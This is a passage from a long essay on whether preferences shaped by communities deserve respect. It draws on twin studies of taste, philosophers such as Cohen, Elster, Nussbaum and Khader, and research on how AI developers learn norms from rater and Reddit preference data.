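Taste may depend on how people look at art as well as how often they see it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, an experiment on difficult portraits, inexperienced viewers came to like the portraits more when they repeatedly evaluated them, but not when they only became familiar with them. Repeated evaluation is closer than familiarity to what Hume meant by practice. People also do it in museum classes and in families that discuss pictures at dinner, so a community can influence its members' taste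 by getting them to look carefully, even if nobody tells them what to conclude.

### Twins who disagree

Bourdieu's account implies that people who grew up together should have similar tastes. Twin studies can test this and also look for genetic influence. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a 2015 study in which Laura Germine and her colleagues asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins to rate the attractiveness of 200 faces. They estimated that one person's preferences agree with other people's about 50%. The disagreement came mostly from experiences that twins did not share.

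*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these twins' ratings, along with their ratings of scenes and abstract images. One of its two main measures, taste-typicality, is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average ratings of everyone else. The other, evaluation-bias, is how high a person's ratings are overall, whichever pictures they prefer. Genes accounted for 26% to 41% of the differences between people in most of these measures. For the typicality of people's taste in faces, genes accounted for 33%, and the other 67% came from experiences unique to each twin or from measurement error.

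This is hard to reconcile with a simple community account. Twins usually have the same parents, go to the same school and hear the same local opinions about who is good-looking. If these shared influences mattered most, fraternal twins would resemble each other almost as much as identical twins do. When Bignardi and colleagues allowed for an effect of the shared environment on typicality for faces, they estimated that effect at 3%, though with a wide margin of error.

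But the twins in the study were 45 years old on average, and many must have had different jobs, partners and friends for decades. In the model, any influence from these counts as unique experience. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting influence from the childhood home than against the influence of communities people join as adults.

Typicality also doesn't show whether two people share the same preferences. If most people like both beards and freckles, a twin who dislikes only beards and a twin who dislikes only freckles can be equally far from the usual taste yet disagree with each other. Bignardi and colleagues therefore also compared each pair's ratings directly. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, the correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Sharing a home and all their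 genes made people only slightly more likely to agree on which pictures they preferred.

Abstract images were the exception to the genetic results. In the best-fitting model, genes had no effect on how closely a person's taste in these images matched other people's, and the shared environment accounted for 29% of the differences. Bourdieu would predict this, since abstract pictures have no attractive subject and people may need to learn how to look at them. However, the estimate is uncertain, because a fuller model was consistent with a genetic share of up to 37%, and the second group of twins, which Bignardi and colleagues used to check their other results, had not rated any abstract images.

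Studies of twins from one country cannot detect an influence shared by everyone there, so researchers also need to compare countries. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* reports an analysis of more than 2.5 million ratings of people's traits based on their faces. Country and region together accounted for at most 5% of the variation in ratings of any trait. The sample included few people from Africa or Asia, and some of the agreement between countries may come from watching the same films. Even so, the country people live in does not seem to be the main reason they disagree about faces.

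### Shared, communal and personal taste

A dislike of certain sounds is the best candidate for a taste that people share everywhere. The Tsimane', the Pakistani listeners and Westerners all disliked very rough combinations of notes, despite having very different music. People everywhere may also like symmetrical faces, though much of the research comes from societies where people see many of the same faces in advertisements and films.

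Agreement within one society does not show that a taste is universal. In the twin study, people agreed more about scenes than about the other two kinds of picture. They may have been responding to something that pleases all people, or to a shared Australian idea of a good view. The same uncertainty applies to Cutting's study, in which children of different ages tended to choose the same paintings, apparently those with brighter colours, and their choices did not match the adults'. The children could have learned this preference from picture books, though they are unlikely to have learned it from art books.

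Communal influence is clearest in the liking for consonance, where groups that hear the same acoustic difference value it differently. It probably also helps determine which Impressionist paintings people admire. A community can have this effect just by continuing to print the same pictures, whether or not it approves of them. Music Lab visitors could see the download counts that influenced them, but few of Cutting's students could have known how often a picture had appeared in books.

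Tastes were most personal for abstract images. Differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of these images, compared with 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Some of these differences may still come from communities that have nothing to do with art. In *Taste in Art*, Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017) found that people who had just attended a lecture with pictures of stained body tissue gave higher ratings to certain abstract paintings. A lecture on local history without pictures had no such effect. A pathologist who looks at stained tissue every day might therefore come to like paintings that her twin sister doesn't. She would probably regard this as a purely personal taste until she learned that her colleagues shared it.

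## Does a social origin weaken a preference's claim to respect?

A pathologist who learns that her colleagues share her taste in abstract paintings has no obvious reason to take hers down, but a cardiologist who learns that she orders early catheterisations mainly because others in her region do has more reason to worry. Philosophers have offered several arguments that a preference counts for less when it comes from a community, and at least one argument for the opposite view.

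Respecting a preference can mean leaving someone free to act on it, giving it weight when deciding what to provide, or treating it as evidence that the thing preferred is good. It is possible to do one of these without the others. For example, most people think their neighbours should be free to buy lottery tickets, but few would subsidise the tickets or conclude that they are a good investment.

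### Believing what one's teachers believed

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Gifford Archives), he recalls that at Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic claim, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true just because of what its words mean, while a synthetic claim is true for some more substantial reason. Harvard's W. V. Quine had argued this distinction was a mistake. Cohen studied Quine's arguments and rejected them, but most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard accepted them, and he could not believe this was an accident. In some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone to Oxford is no reason to think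 the distinction is sound.

Cohen's general argument runs as follows:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than its rival if you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than the other side's.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who grew up believing the rival.
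4. Therefore these beliefs are irrational.

Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. He meant only that upbringing explains why two equally thoughtful people differ, not that such beliefs have no grounds. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round can dismiss the worry, because she has much better evidence than a flat-earther. Cohen can't dismiss it by pointing to the deeper case for the distinction that he heard at Oxford, because he would have heard an equally deep case against it at Harvard.

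Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, favors a narrower principle, since nearly every belief owes something to an irrelevant cause. People should revise a belief only to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief itself and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. Suppose you take part in a study, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The researchers then tell you that they used hidden images to bias half the participants towards that conclusion. You now have good reason to be less confident, even if you were in the other half. Cohen was in a similar position, because he thought the two universities were equally good, and one group of students had to be wrong. He could have worried less if he had known, for example, that Quine was unusually charismatic and that Oxford's leading philosophers were dull.

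Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that some worries about upbringing then disappear. Vavova replies that people can still discover that they have failed to follow their own standards.

Cohen's argument is weaker against preferences than against valuations because it depends on a conflict between rival claims. "Jazz is better than pop" conflicts with "pop is better than jazz", but one person's liking for jazz does not conflict with another's liking for pop, so neither has to be mistaken. The political philosopher Brian Barry put an intermediate case to Cohen, in which two people see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen thought it would be odd for them to keep disagreeing once they accepted that only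 their backgrounds explained the difference. Cohen's view is plausible if each still thinks the other has misjudged the play, but if they only enjoyed it to different degrees, they have nothing to revise.

A social origin does threaten some preferences, however. Schechter's *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* describes how the philosopher Adam Elga realised that he probably preferred a certain shaving cream because his university had put a can in its welcome package for students. Schechter had gone to the same university and realised the same had happened to him.

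In Schechter's account, many states of mind can be fitting or unfitting, much as a belief can be true or false. Fear is fitting only if there is danger. A preference for something as a means to an end is fitting only if it is a good means. Learning where a preference came from undermines it by making it hard to explain how the person could have ended up with a fitting one. If someone prefers a brand only because they got a free can, it would be a coincidence if that brand gave the best shave.

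Things that people want for their own sake are harder cases. Followers of David Hume think such desires cannot be rational or irrational, so nothing about their origin could undermine them. Schechter disagrees, citing someone who wants to dance like a chicken for its own sake and then learns that a party entertainer hypnotised him. But of all his examples, Schechter met the most resistance when he suggested that a man's preference for jazz might be undermined by learning that it began with a teenage wish to be different. The resistance seems justified. The teenage wish explains only how the man started listening. After thirty years, he probably continues because he enjoys jazz, whereas the hypnotised dancer has no comparable reason to keep dancing.

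### Wanting what one can get

Some preferences come from a lack of alternatives. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. As an argument:

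1. People sometimes stop wanting something because they cannot have it.
2. In such cases, the restriction causes their contentment.
3. Contentment that a restriction causes cannot justify the restriction.
4. Therefore the fact that people are content does not always justify what they have.

The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* adds that if preferences adapted to everything, they would give no guidance, because people would be satisfied whatever anyone did.

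The economist Amartya Sen thought the same of people's reports about their own lives. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but they had apparently learned to expect very little.

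In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years, thinking abuse was part of a woman's lot. She later left, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she did not protest because she knew nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government awareness programme, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner.

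Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, so it gives no grounds for criticising the kiln's wages if Jayamma accepts them. What she calls platonism relies only on an independent account of what is good, so it gives no weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back. Nussbaum begins from a list of capabilities that a decent society should guarantee, such as being able to live in good health and safe from violence, though people remain free not to use them. People's desires help to shape the list and give it some support, but are not its foundation.

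The women's later preference for better hygiene is stronger evidence than their earlier one because they had by then lived with both better and worse hygiene. This is true even if, as a sceptic could say, the programme merely replaced one socially formed preference with another.

Nussbaum's examples also differ from one another. Jayamma had only stopped hoping for equal wages and would presumably have accepted them at once, so her silence doesn't show that she preferred lower pay. The philosopher Serene Khader has warned against confusing losing hope for something with not wanting it. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three mistakes that well-meaning outsiders make. They assume that what a person chooses among bad options is what she would want if she had better ones. They overlook that she may be giving up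 one good to protect another, as when a wife risks HIV because refusing her husband would mean losing her income and physical safety. They also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader does not think such preferences must be irrational or unconscious. She wants institutions to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives.

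In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader considers a teenage girl who leaves school to marry. Schooling would not get her a decent job, and marriage offers some security. A policy that tries only to raise her ambitions does nothing to improve these options, and one that denies loans to girls who leave school makes them worse. According to the review, it is unclear why Khader would call a preference adaptive when only the options are at fault. That objection is fair, but it concerns the label, and Khader seems right on the practical question. The girl's choice is poor evidence that early marriage is good for girls, but it is good evidence about which of her two options is better. Taking marriage away without offering anything else would leave her worse off.

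### Whether a preference is one's own

People usually think that they should defer to someone's choices because those choices are her own. Perhaps a preference that a community has given her is not fully hers. The philosopher John Christman does not draw that conclusion, because, as he observes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (2020), an article that first appeared in 1991, nobody is self-made. He looks instead at how the preference developed. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which support this argument:

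1. A preference has a full claim to respect only if it is the person's own.
2. It is her own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, and nothing may have inhibited it.
3. Some preferences that people take from their communities fail this test.
4. Therefore those preferences have a weaker claim.

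A social origin alone does not weaken a preference's claim to respect. A woman who learns that she loves opera because her grandmother played it every Sunday will probably be glad, while a man who learns that he fears foreigners because his uncle told him lies may not be. In a later version of his account, Christman asked whether people would feel alienated from a preference if they reflected on its history. This test also covers preferences they could not have resisted as children.

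The test seems to require a good deal of self-knowledge, and Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that this may be more than most people can achieve. The magazine editor who rejects sentences as "not us" cannot state her standard, but she does not need to, since the test concerns how she acquired it. A colleague could show her fifty sentences she has struck out, remind her of the boss who used to mock such sentences, and ask whether she minds having learned to dislike them that way.

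Her answer would still be hard to interpret. She cannot observe the boss's influence directly, so she has to take the history on trust. Asking her for reasons may also change her view for a few weeks, as it did for the students who chose posters. And she will judge her training partly by standards she learned from it.

It would be better to tell her the history and watch what she does over the following months. If she asks a colleague to check her cuts, or makes herself read writers she used to avoid, she has in effect disowned the standard. If she goes on as before without regret, she has probably endorsed it, though she may only be finding the habit hard to break. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, allows for such unspoken endorsement. In his example, a talented scientist and pianist devotes herself to curing cancer without ever consciously comparing the value of medicine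 and music. She can still be deciding for herself, provided she would judge her work valuable if she thought about it.

Colburn adds a condition that helps separate harmless influences from harmful ones. He calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it is hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then wants ice cream. Once they find out, they either have some other reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving, so the flashes no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Colburn thinks sour grapes work the same way, because the fox could not go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it.

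Most communal influence goes unnoticed, though no one deliberately conceals it. The editor could know all about her first boss's influence and still wince at the same sentences. Zajonc's participants knew they were repeating the invented words, but probably didn't know that repetition affected their opinion of the words. To test whether their response would have survived a full explanation, researchers could explain the influence to a random half of the participants and compare both groups a month later.

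Some philosophers think that neither reflection nor a lack of covert influence is enough to make a preference autonomous. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes, but whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She disapproves of her reluctance. On some theories she would be more autonomous if she suppressed it, which seems backwards. She might also pass Christman's test, if she judges her upbringing by the values it gave her and approves of it.

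The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes relational accounts of autonomy, which start from the idea that people are socially and historically embedded. Some of these accounts add requirements that the obedient wife would fail, such as regarding herself as other people's equal or living free from oppression.

Khader objects that this makes oppressed people less autonomous by definition. Autonomy protects people from others who think they know best, so those with the least power would lose that protection. She also compares a girl who has learned that women should not earn money with a boy who has learned that he should earn it because he is a boy. Both have absorbed their community's norms, so it is strange to say that only the girl lacks autonomy. Her belief is a problem because it is false and harms her.

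According to the review of Khader's book, this reasoning infers what autonomy is from what would be good to do. That would be a mistake if autonomy were a natural fact like blood pressure. But philosophers use the concept to decide whose choices others should defer to, so the effects of a definition are relevant to whether they should adopt it. The obedient wife's friends can think her upbringing wronged her and still let her decide who washes the dishes.

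### What communities make it possible to value

In all these arguments, the community's influence is a possible threat. The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that some goods could not exist without it. In "Irreducibly Social Goods", he objected to the view that what is good for a society is just the sum of what is good for each member. That view fits a flood barrier, which protects each household separately even though the households have to build it together, but not a culture. People can value a certain kind of heroism or artistic experience only where a language and shared practices make it conceivable. If the experience is good, Taylor argued, the culture that makes it possible must be good too, and not merely as a replaceable tool.

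Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that valuing something is more than wanting it, since people can love, respect, admire or simply use things, and each attitude calls for different conduct. Social norms determine which conduct expresses which attitude, so nobody can honour a guest where no gesture counts as honouring. MacIntyre's internal goods are similar, because people can achieve them only by taking part in a practice.

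This suggests an argument in the other direction:

1. People can value many things only by relying on standards that they share with others.
2. Nobody can create such standards alone.
3. If a social origin weakened a preference's claim to respect, it would therefore weaken the claims of friendship, scholarship and art.
4. These claims are not weak, so a social origin does not in itself weaken a claim.

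An outsider who tried alone to acquire the taste for clashing notes shared by the Lithuanian women who sing *sutartinės*, for example, would hear the same sounds without the practice that gives them their point. If the tradition were lost, giving each singer a recording would not make up for it, because part of what she values is singing with others who hear the music as she does. A defender of the individualist view could reply that the loss still consists of what each singer misses. Taylor could accept that only individuals suffer the loss and still insist that nobody can describe it without mentioning something shared.

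The argument does not show that everything a community makes possible is worth having. The Pakistani father who killed his daughter also relied on shared standards of what honour was and how to restore it. He could not have valued honour in that way without them, but this is no defence of what he did. Taylor and Anderson refute the idea that social influence always corrupts a preference. People still have to judge each practice by its effects and by what its members, including those with the least say, can tell others about it.

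### Judging institutions by the preferences they produce

Economists often judge an institution by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the institution has shaped those preferences, this becomes circular:

1. Satisfying people's preferences justifies an institution only if those preferences are an independent standard.
2. Institutions shape the preferences of the people who live under them.
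3. Therefore satisfying those preferences cannot by itself justify the institution.

Suppose a town can maintain either a concert hall or a sports ground, and people value whichever one they grew up with at 8 out of 10 and the other at 5. A survey now will show that the town chose well, whichever one it built a generation ago.

People with different upbringings sometimes prefer the same option. If people who grew up with the sports ground valued the hall at 7 and the sports ground at 6, both groups would prefer the hall, and the town could choose it without deciding whose upbringing was better. The evidence from Andhra Pradesh is useful partly because the women's preferences changed in only one direction. Ideally, researchers would also follow people who moved from better conditions to worse, since some people prefer whatever they have now.

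Bowles thought that endogenous preferences also create a kind of market failure, because a person's preferences affect others in ways that no contract covers. A taste for smoking harms other people, for example, and a norm of generosity benefits them. Nothing ensures that communities pass on the preferences that would be best for everyone, and some have kept up blood feuds for generations. The public therefore has an interest in how people acquire their preferences, even when every purchase is voluntary. Bowles admitted that economists who took this into account would have to face the traditional liberal reluctance to rank some ends above others.

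One reply is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully. Nussbaum discusses several economists and philosophers who tried to repair welfarism this way. Better information would correct a false belief about headache pills, but people who grew up with the concert hall may know everything about sport and still prefer music.

The economist Robert Sugden avoids the problem by using opportunity rather than preferences as the standard. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have reason to want more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, on terms that others will accept. Economists then do not need to know whether a preference is stable, consistent or truly the person's own. This approach suits shaving cream, because a shop can stock ten brands and let customers change their minds. It helps less when the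 town has money for only one building. It also does little for people who have never learned to want what a new opportunity offers, like the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme.

Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in *The Limits of Opportunity-Only* (2021), argue that Sugden's criterion should also cover people's capacity to form and revise their own preferences. On this view, one should ask whether an institution lets people try alternatives, hear criticism and learn from experience. The town would do better with a hall that also lent out instruments, or with school trips to a sports ground elsewhere, than with a building that only pleased the people who already used it.

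Communities differ in how much they teach people to value that capacity. Bowles reports a comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies in which how people made their living predicted quite well whether they raised children to comply or to assert themselves. Dold and Rizzo's standard is therefore still somewhat circular. But it is less one-sided than its rivals, because someone who can revise her preferences can also decide to value obedience, while someone who has learned only to obey may have no opportunity to decide otherwise.

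### A brand, a clinical habit and a musical taste

A woman moved twenty years ago from a state where one brand of coffee dominated, and she still buys that brand more often than her neighbours do. If she buys it because she thinks it tastes better, Schechter's test applies. Growing up where a brand dominates is a poor way to find the best coffee, so she has reason to try a blind tasting. But she may answer that it reminds her of her mother's kitchen. That reason does not depend on the coffee's quality or on anything being hidden from her, and in Anderson's terms, buying it may express affection. She should be free to buy it for either reason. But a competition authority should not treat the brand's large market share in her old state as proof that its coffee is better, since many people there may buy it because shops stock little else.

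The cardiologist who favours early catheterisation is choosing for other people, so her autonomy gives her preference little protection. She might pass Christman's test, welcoming how her teachers formed her judgement, and still be wrong about her patients. Her position is close to Cohen's. If she knows that equally competent doctors elsewhere treat similar patients differently, she has an independent reason to think that one group may be mistaken. She would have less reason to worry if her hospital performed the procedure unusually well. Yarandi (2023) argues that learning about an irrelevant influence sometimes gives people a reason to investigate a belief without requiring them to abandon it. That seems right for her, because abruptly stopping early catheterisation could harm patients too. She should compare outcomes and meanwhile tell her patients that other doctors might advise them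 to wait.

A Bostonian who likes consonant chords has little reason to change his taste. If he believes that everyone naturally finds them pleasant, the Tsimane' are evidence against him, but he can give up that belief and still enjoy the chords. He has not talked himself out of liking other music because he couldn't get it, and he would probably go on enjoying the chords after learning that his taste came from the songs he grew up with. When his city decides which concerts to fund, his preference deserves as much weight as anyone else's, but no more. If the city pays only for the kind of music he likes and then cites full concert halls as proof that residents want nothing else, it is relying on a taste that its own spending helped to create.

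## How AI developers infer a community's unstated norms

An AI system that drafted sentences for the magazine would have to follow a house style that the editors cannot state. Its developers could let it learn as a trainee does, from what the editors accept and strike out. Chatbot developers already do roughly this. They mostly collect choices from paid raters, but some researchers now use votes and replies from online communities.

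### From choices to scores

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI outputs people chose. A rater typically reads a question and two replies, A and B, and picks the one she thinks is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives a score to any reply. To connect scores with choices, they often assume the Bradley–Terry model, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. If the replies have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

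P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so only that difference matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by reducing −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply) for each comparison. This value is large when the rejected reply has the higher score. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. In a newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and use the comparisons to adjust the chatbot itself.

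Raters do not have to explain their choices, so those choices can reflect preferences they cannot articulate. But the data do not show whether a rater liked the reply she chose or thought she ought to choose it. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone comparing two suggestions for relaxing television. She may pick the nature documentary over *Love Island* because it seems more respectable, whatever she watches at home. A reward model trained on that choice would treat her compliance with a social norm as her own taste.

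### What pooling hides

Suppose 60% of raters belong to one community and 40% to another. In the first, 90% prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, while in the second, 90% prefer the gentle reply. If the developers pool all the choices, the blunt reply wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time.

A reward model that fits these data gives the blunt reply a lead of 0.32 points. It would give the same lead for a single community whose members were all nearly indifferent. But hardly anyone here is indifferent, and separate models for each community would give leads of 2.2 points in opposite directions. A chatbot that always gave the blunt reply would please 58% of people overall but only 10% of the smaller community. A chatbot given each user's community could please 90% of both. More choices of the same kind would not help, because the developers need to know who made each choice, or at least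 have some sign of the community in the question.

Sorting raters by demographic group may not find the communities that matter. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but women also disagreed a great deal with other women, and liberals with other liberals. Agreement about toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models that learned from every rating, including the disagreements, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models that learned only from the majority's verdict on each reply.

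Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people by their choices. They assume that people agree on how well each option serves a given value but weigh the values differently. Their method, which they tried on choices between train journeys, looks for a small number of groups with different weights. Using only one group would pool everyone together, while giving each person a separate group would fit everyone but provide no summary. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with developers treating disagreement as a sign of distinct types of user rather than as noise.

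The assumption of shared meanings is plausible for trains, since travellers can agree on which one is faster, but it is less plausible for manners. Members of r/RoastMe, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to insult them, may see an insult as friendly when a support group would see it as cruel.

### Replies that nobody was offered

Raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. A chatbot usually writes those replies, and chatbots tend to write similar ones.

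*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the replies of 21 AI models. It used two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four replies to each. Three expressed different values, and the fourth was a standard reply from one of the models.

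People varied widely within every country. The models, answering in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the standard reply, and those people may have been content with what models already write.

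The similarity of the replies also limits what developers can learn from raters. Suppose a religious rater is comparing four chatbot replies to the message "I'm struggling with a loss." If all four are secular, she will choose one of them, and the developers won't learn that she would have welcomed a mention of her faith. When the models wrote four replies to the same request in the usual way, an average of 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

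Zhang and colleagues raised the two figures to 60% and 53% simply by asking a single model for four replies that "represent diverse values". They then tested whether models could learn a preference for each kind of value from such sets of replies. Models trained on the varied sets expressed the target value more than the original model did about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about half the time (roughly chance level) for models trained on ordinary sets. An AI judge made the choices in this test, so it shows that varied replies make a preference learnable, but people might not have liked the results. Zhang and colleagues have since used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, published as the Community Alignment dataset.

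### Putting the criteria into words

A reward model can predict what raters will choose without showing its developers why. Researchers have recently proposed several methods for recovering the raters' criteria.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert the two replies in each pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A neural network then learns to represent these differences with 32 features, only about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on the pairs in which it is strongest. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

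The features predicted choices better than chance but less well than an ordinary reward model. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for the reward model. In the Community Alignment dataset, many raters had explained their choices in their own words. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests caution about this check, since people's explanations may be wrong and a feature that nobody mentioned could still have influenced the choice.

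Across seven datasets, the criteria often conflicted. Reddit users favoured jokes and slang, while the people who rated replies for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, preferred a neutral and formal tone. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, replies that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, often against a reply with toxic content. In an older dataset, raters preferred refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that other datasets favoured polite replies but LMArena-style data did not. Developers commonly mix such datasets, which repeats the pooling problem on a larger scale.

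Pooling also hides disagreement within a dataset. Overall, raters in the Community Alignment dataset strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

A correct description of a pattern can still mislead. In the same dataset, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model might nevertheless learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, even when someone asks how to reduce their emissions.

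Other methods ask a language model directly for the reasons behind people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of choices into a short list of written principles, or a "constitution". In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model suggests reasons for choices in some area of life, groups similar reasons under a name, and scores options on each. These methods produce readable results, but they start from reasons that a language model can think of, and a plausible reason may not be the real one. A method that starts from the differences between replies is more likely to find a criterion that nobody would think to mention.

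Even a good list of principles leaves much undecided. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the majority result decided the choice. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Different language models applying the same principle also agreed about 73% of the time on which reply it favoured. A single model asked twice gave the same answer only 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models came from inconsistency within each model. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%.

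A publisher who distilled the magazine's house style into ten written principles would be in Sue's position at the archaeological dig, and would still need someone who knew how the editors applied them.

### Learning from a community's votes

Paid raters rarely belong to the community whose norms a developer wants to learn. But on Reddit, members of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, vote on each other's comments every day.

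*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these votes to measure norms in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. It drew on a model that the social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in the 1960s, which plots how much a group approves of a behaviour against how much of it someone does. For example, people in a seminar might welcome a little joking but resent a lot of it, and the curve would peak at the ideal amount.

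Real comments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one quality, so Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite them. It might make "ty!" more formal by changing it to "thank you", which means the same. One program then measured the change in formality. Another, trained on the subreddit's past votes, predicted how many more up-votes than down-votes each version would get. If formality rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score rises from 2 to 5, the method attributes the 3-point increase to the added formality.

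The second program correctly predicted which of two real comments had the higher score 73.9% of the time. The resulting curves look sensible. They show people in r/askscience, where members answer scientific questions, favouring supportive comments more than people in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it. In political subreddits, formal and neutral comments did about equally well, but very casual ones did much worse. But nobody on Reddit voted on the rewritten comments, so the curves show only the program's predictions of how each community would react to them.

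Park and colleagues also compared what the same people wrote in different subreddits. This is like studying people who move from one community to another, except that these users could go back and forth. Users of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and risky trades, were more polite and formal in r/stocks and joked less. People who switch styles this readily have probably not internalised either forum's style, and are either complying or identifying with whichever group they are writing for.

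PrefPalette builds on this work. Li and colleagues chose 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as humour and directness, and ten are basic human values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model wrote versions of each comment that differed in one attribute, and small models learned to detect that attribute from pairs of these versions. This training used the Bradley–Terry method, but the "winner" of each pair was the version with more of the attribute rather than the one somebody liked better. A final model learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting a subreddit's votes.

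| Method | Correct predictions of which comment scored higher, average of 45 subreddits |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training on the subreddit's votes | 57.9% |
| Standard reward model | 80.9% |
| ValueScope's vote predictor, which adds the time of posting | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette, which adds the 19 attributes | 84.9% |
| PrefPalette, tested on comments from a later period | 69.3% |

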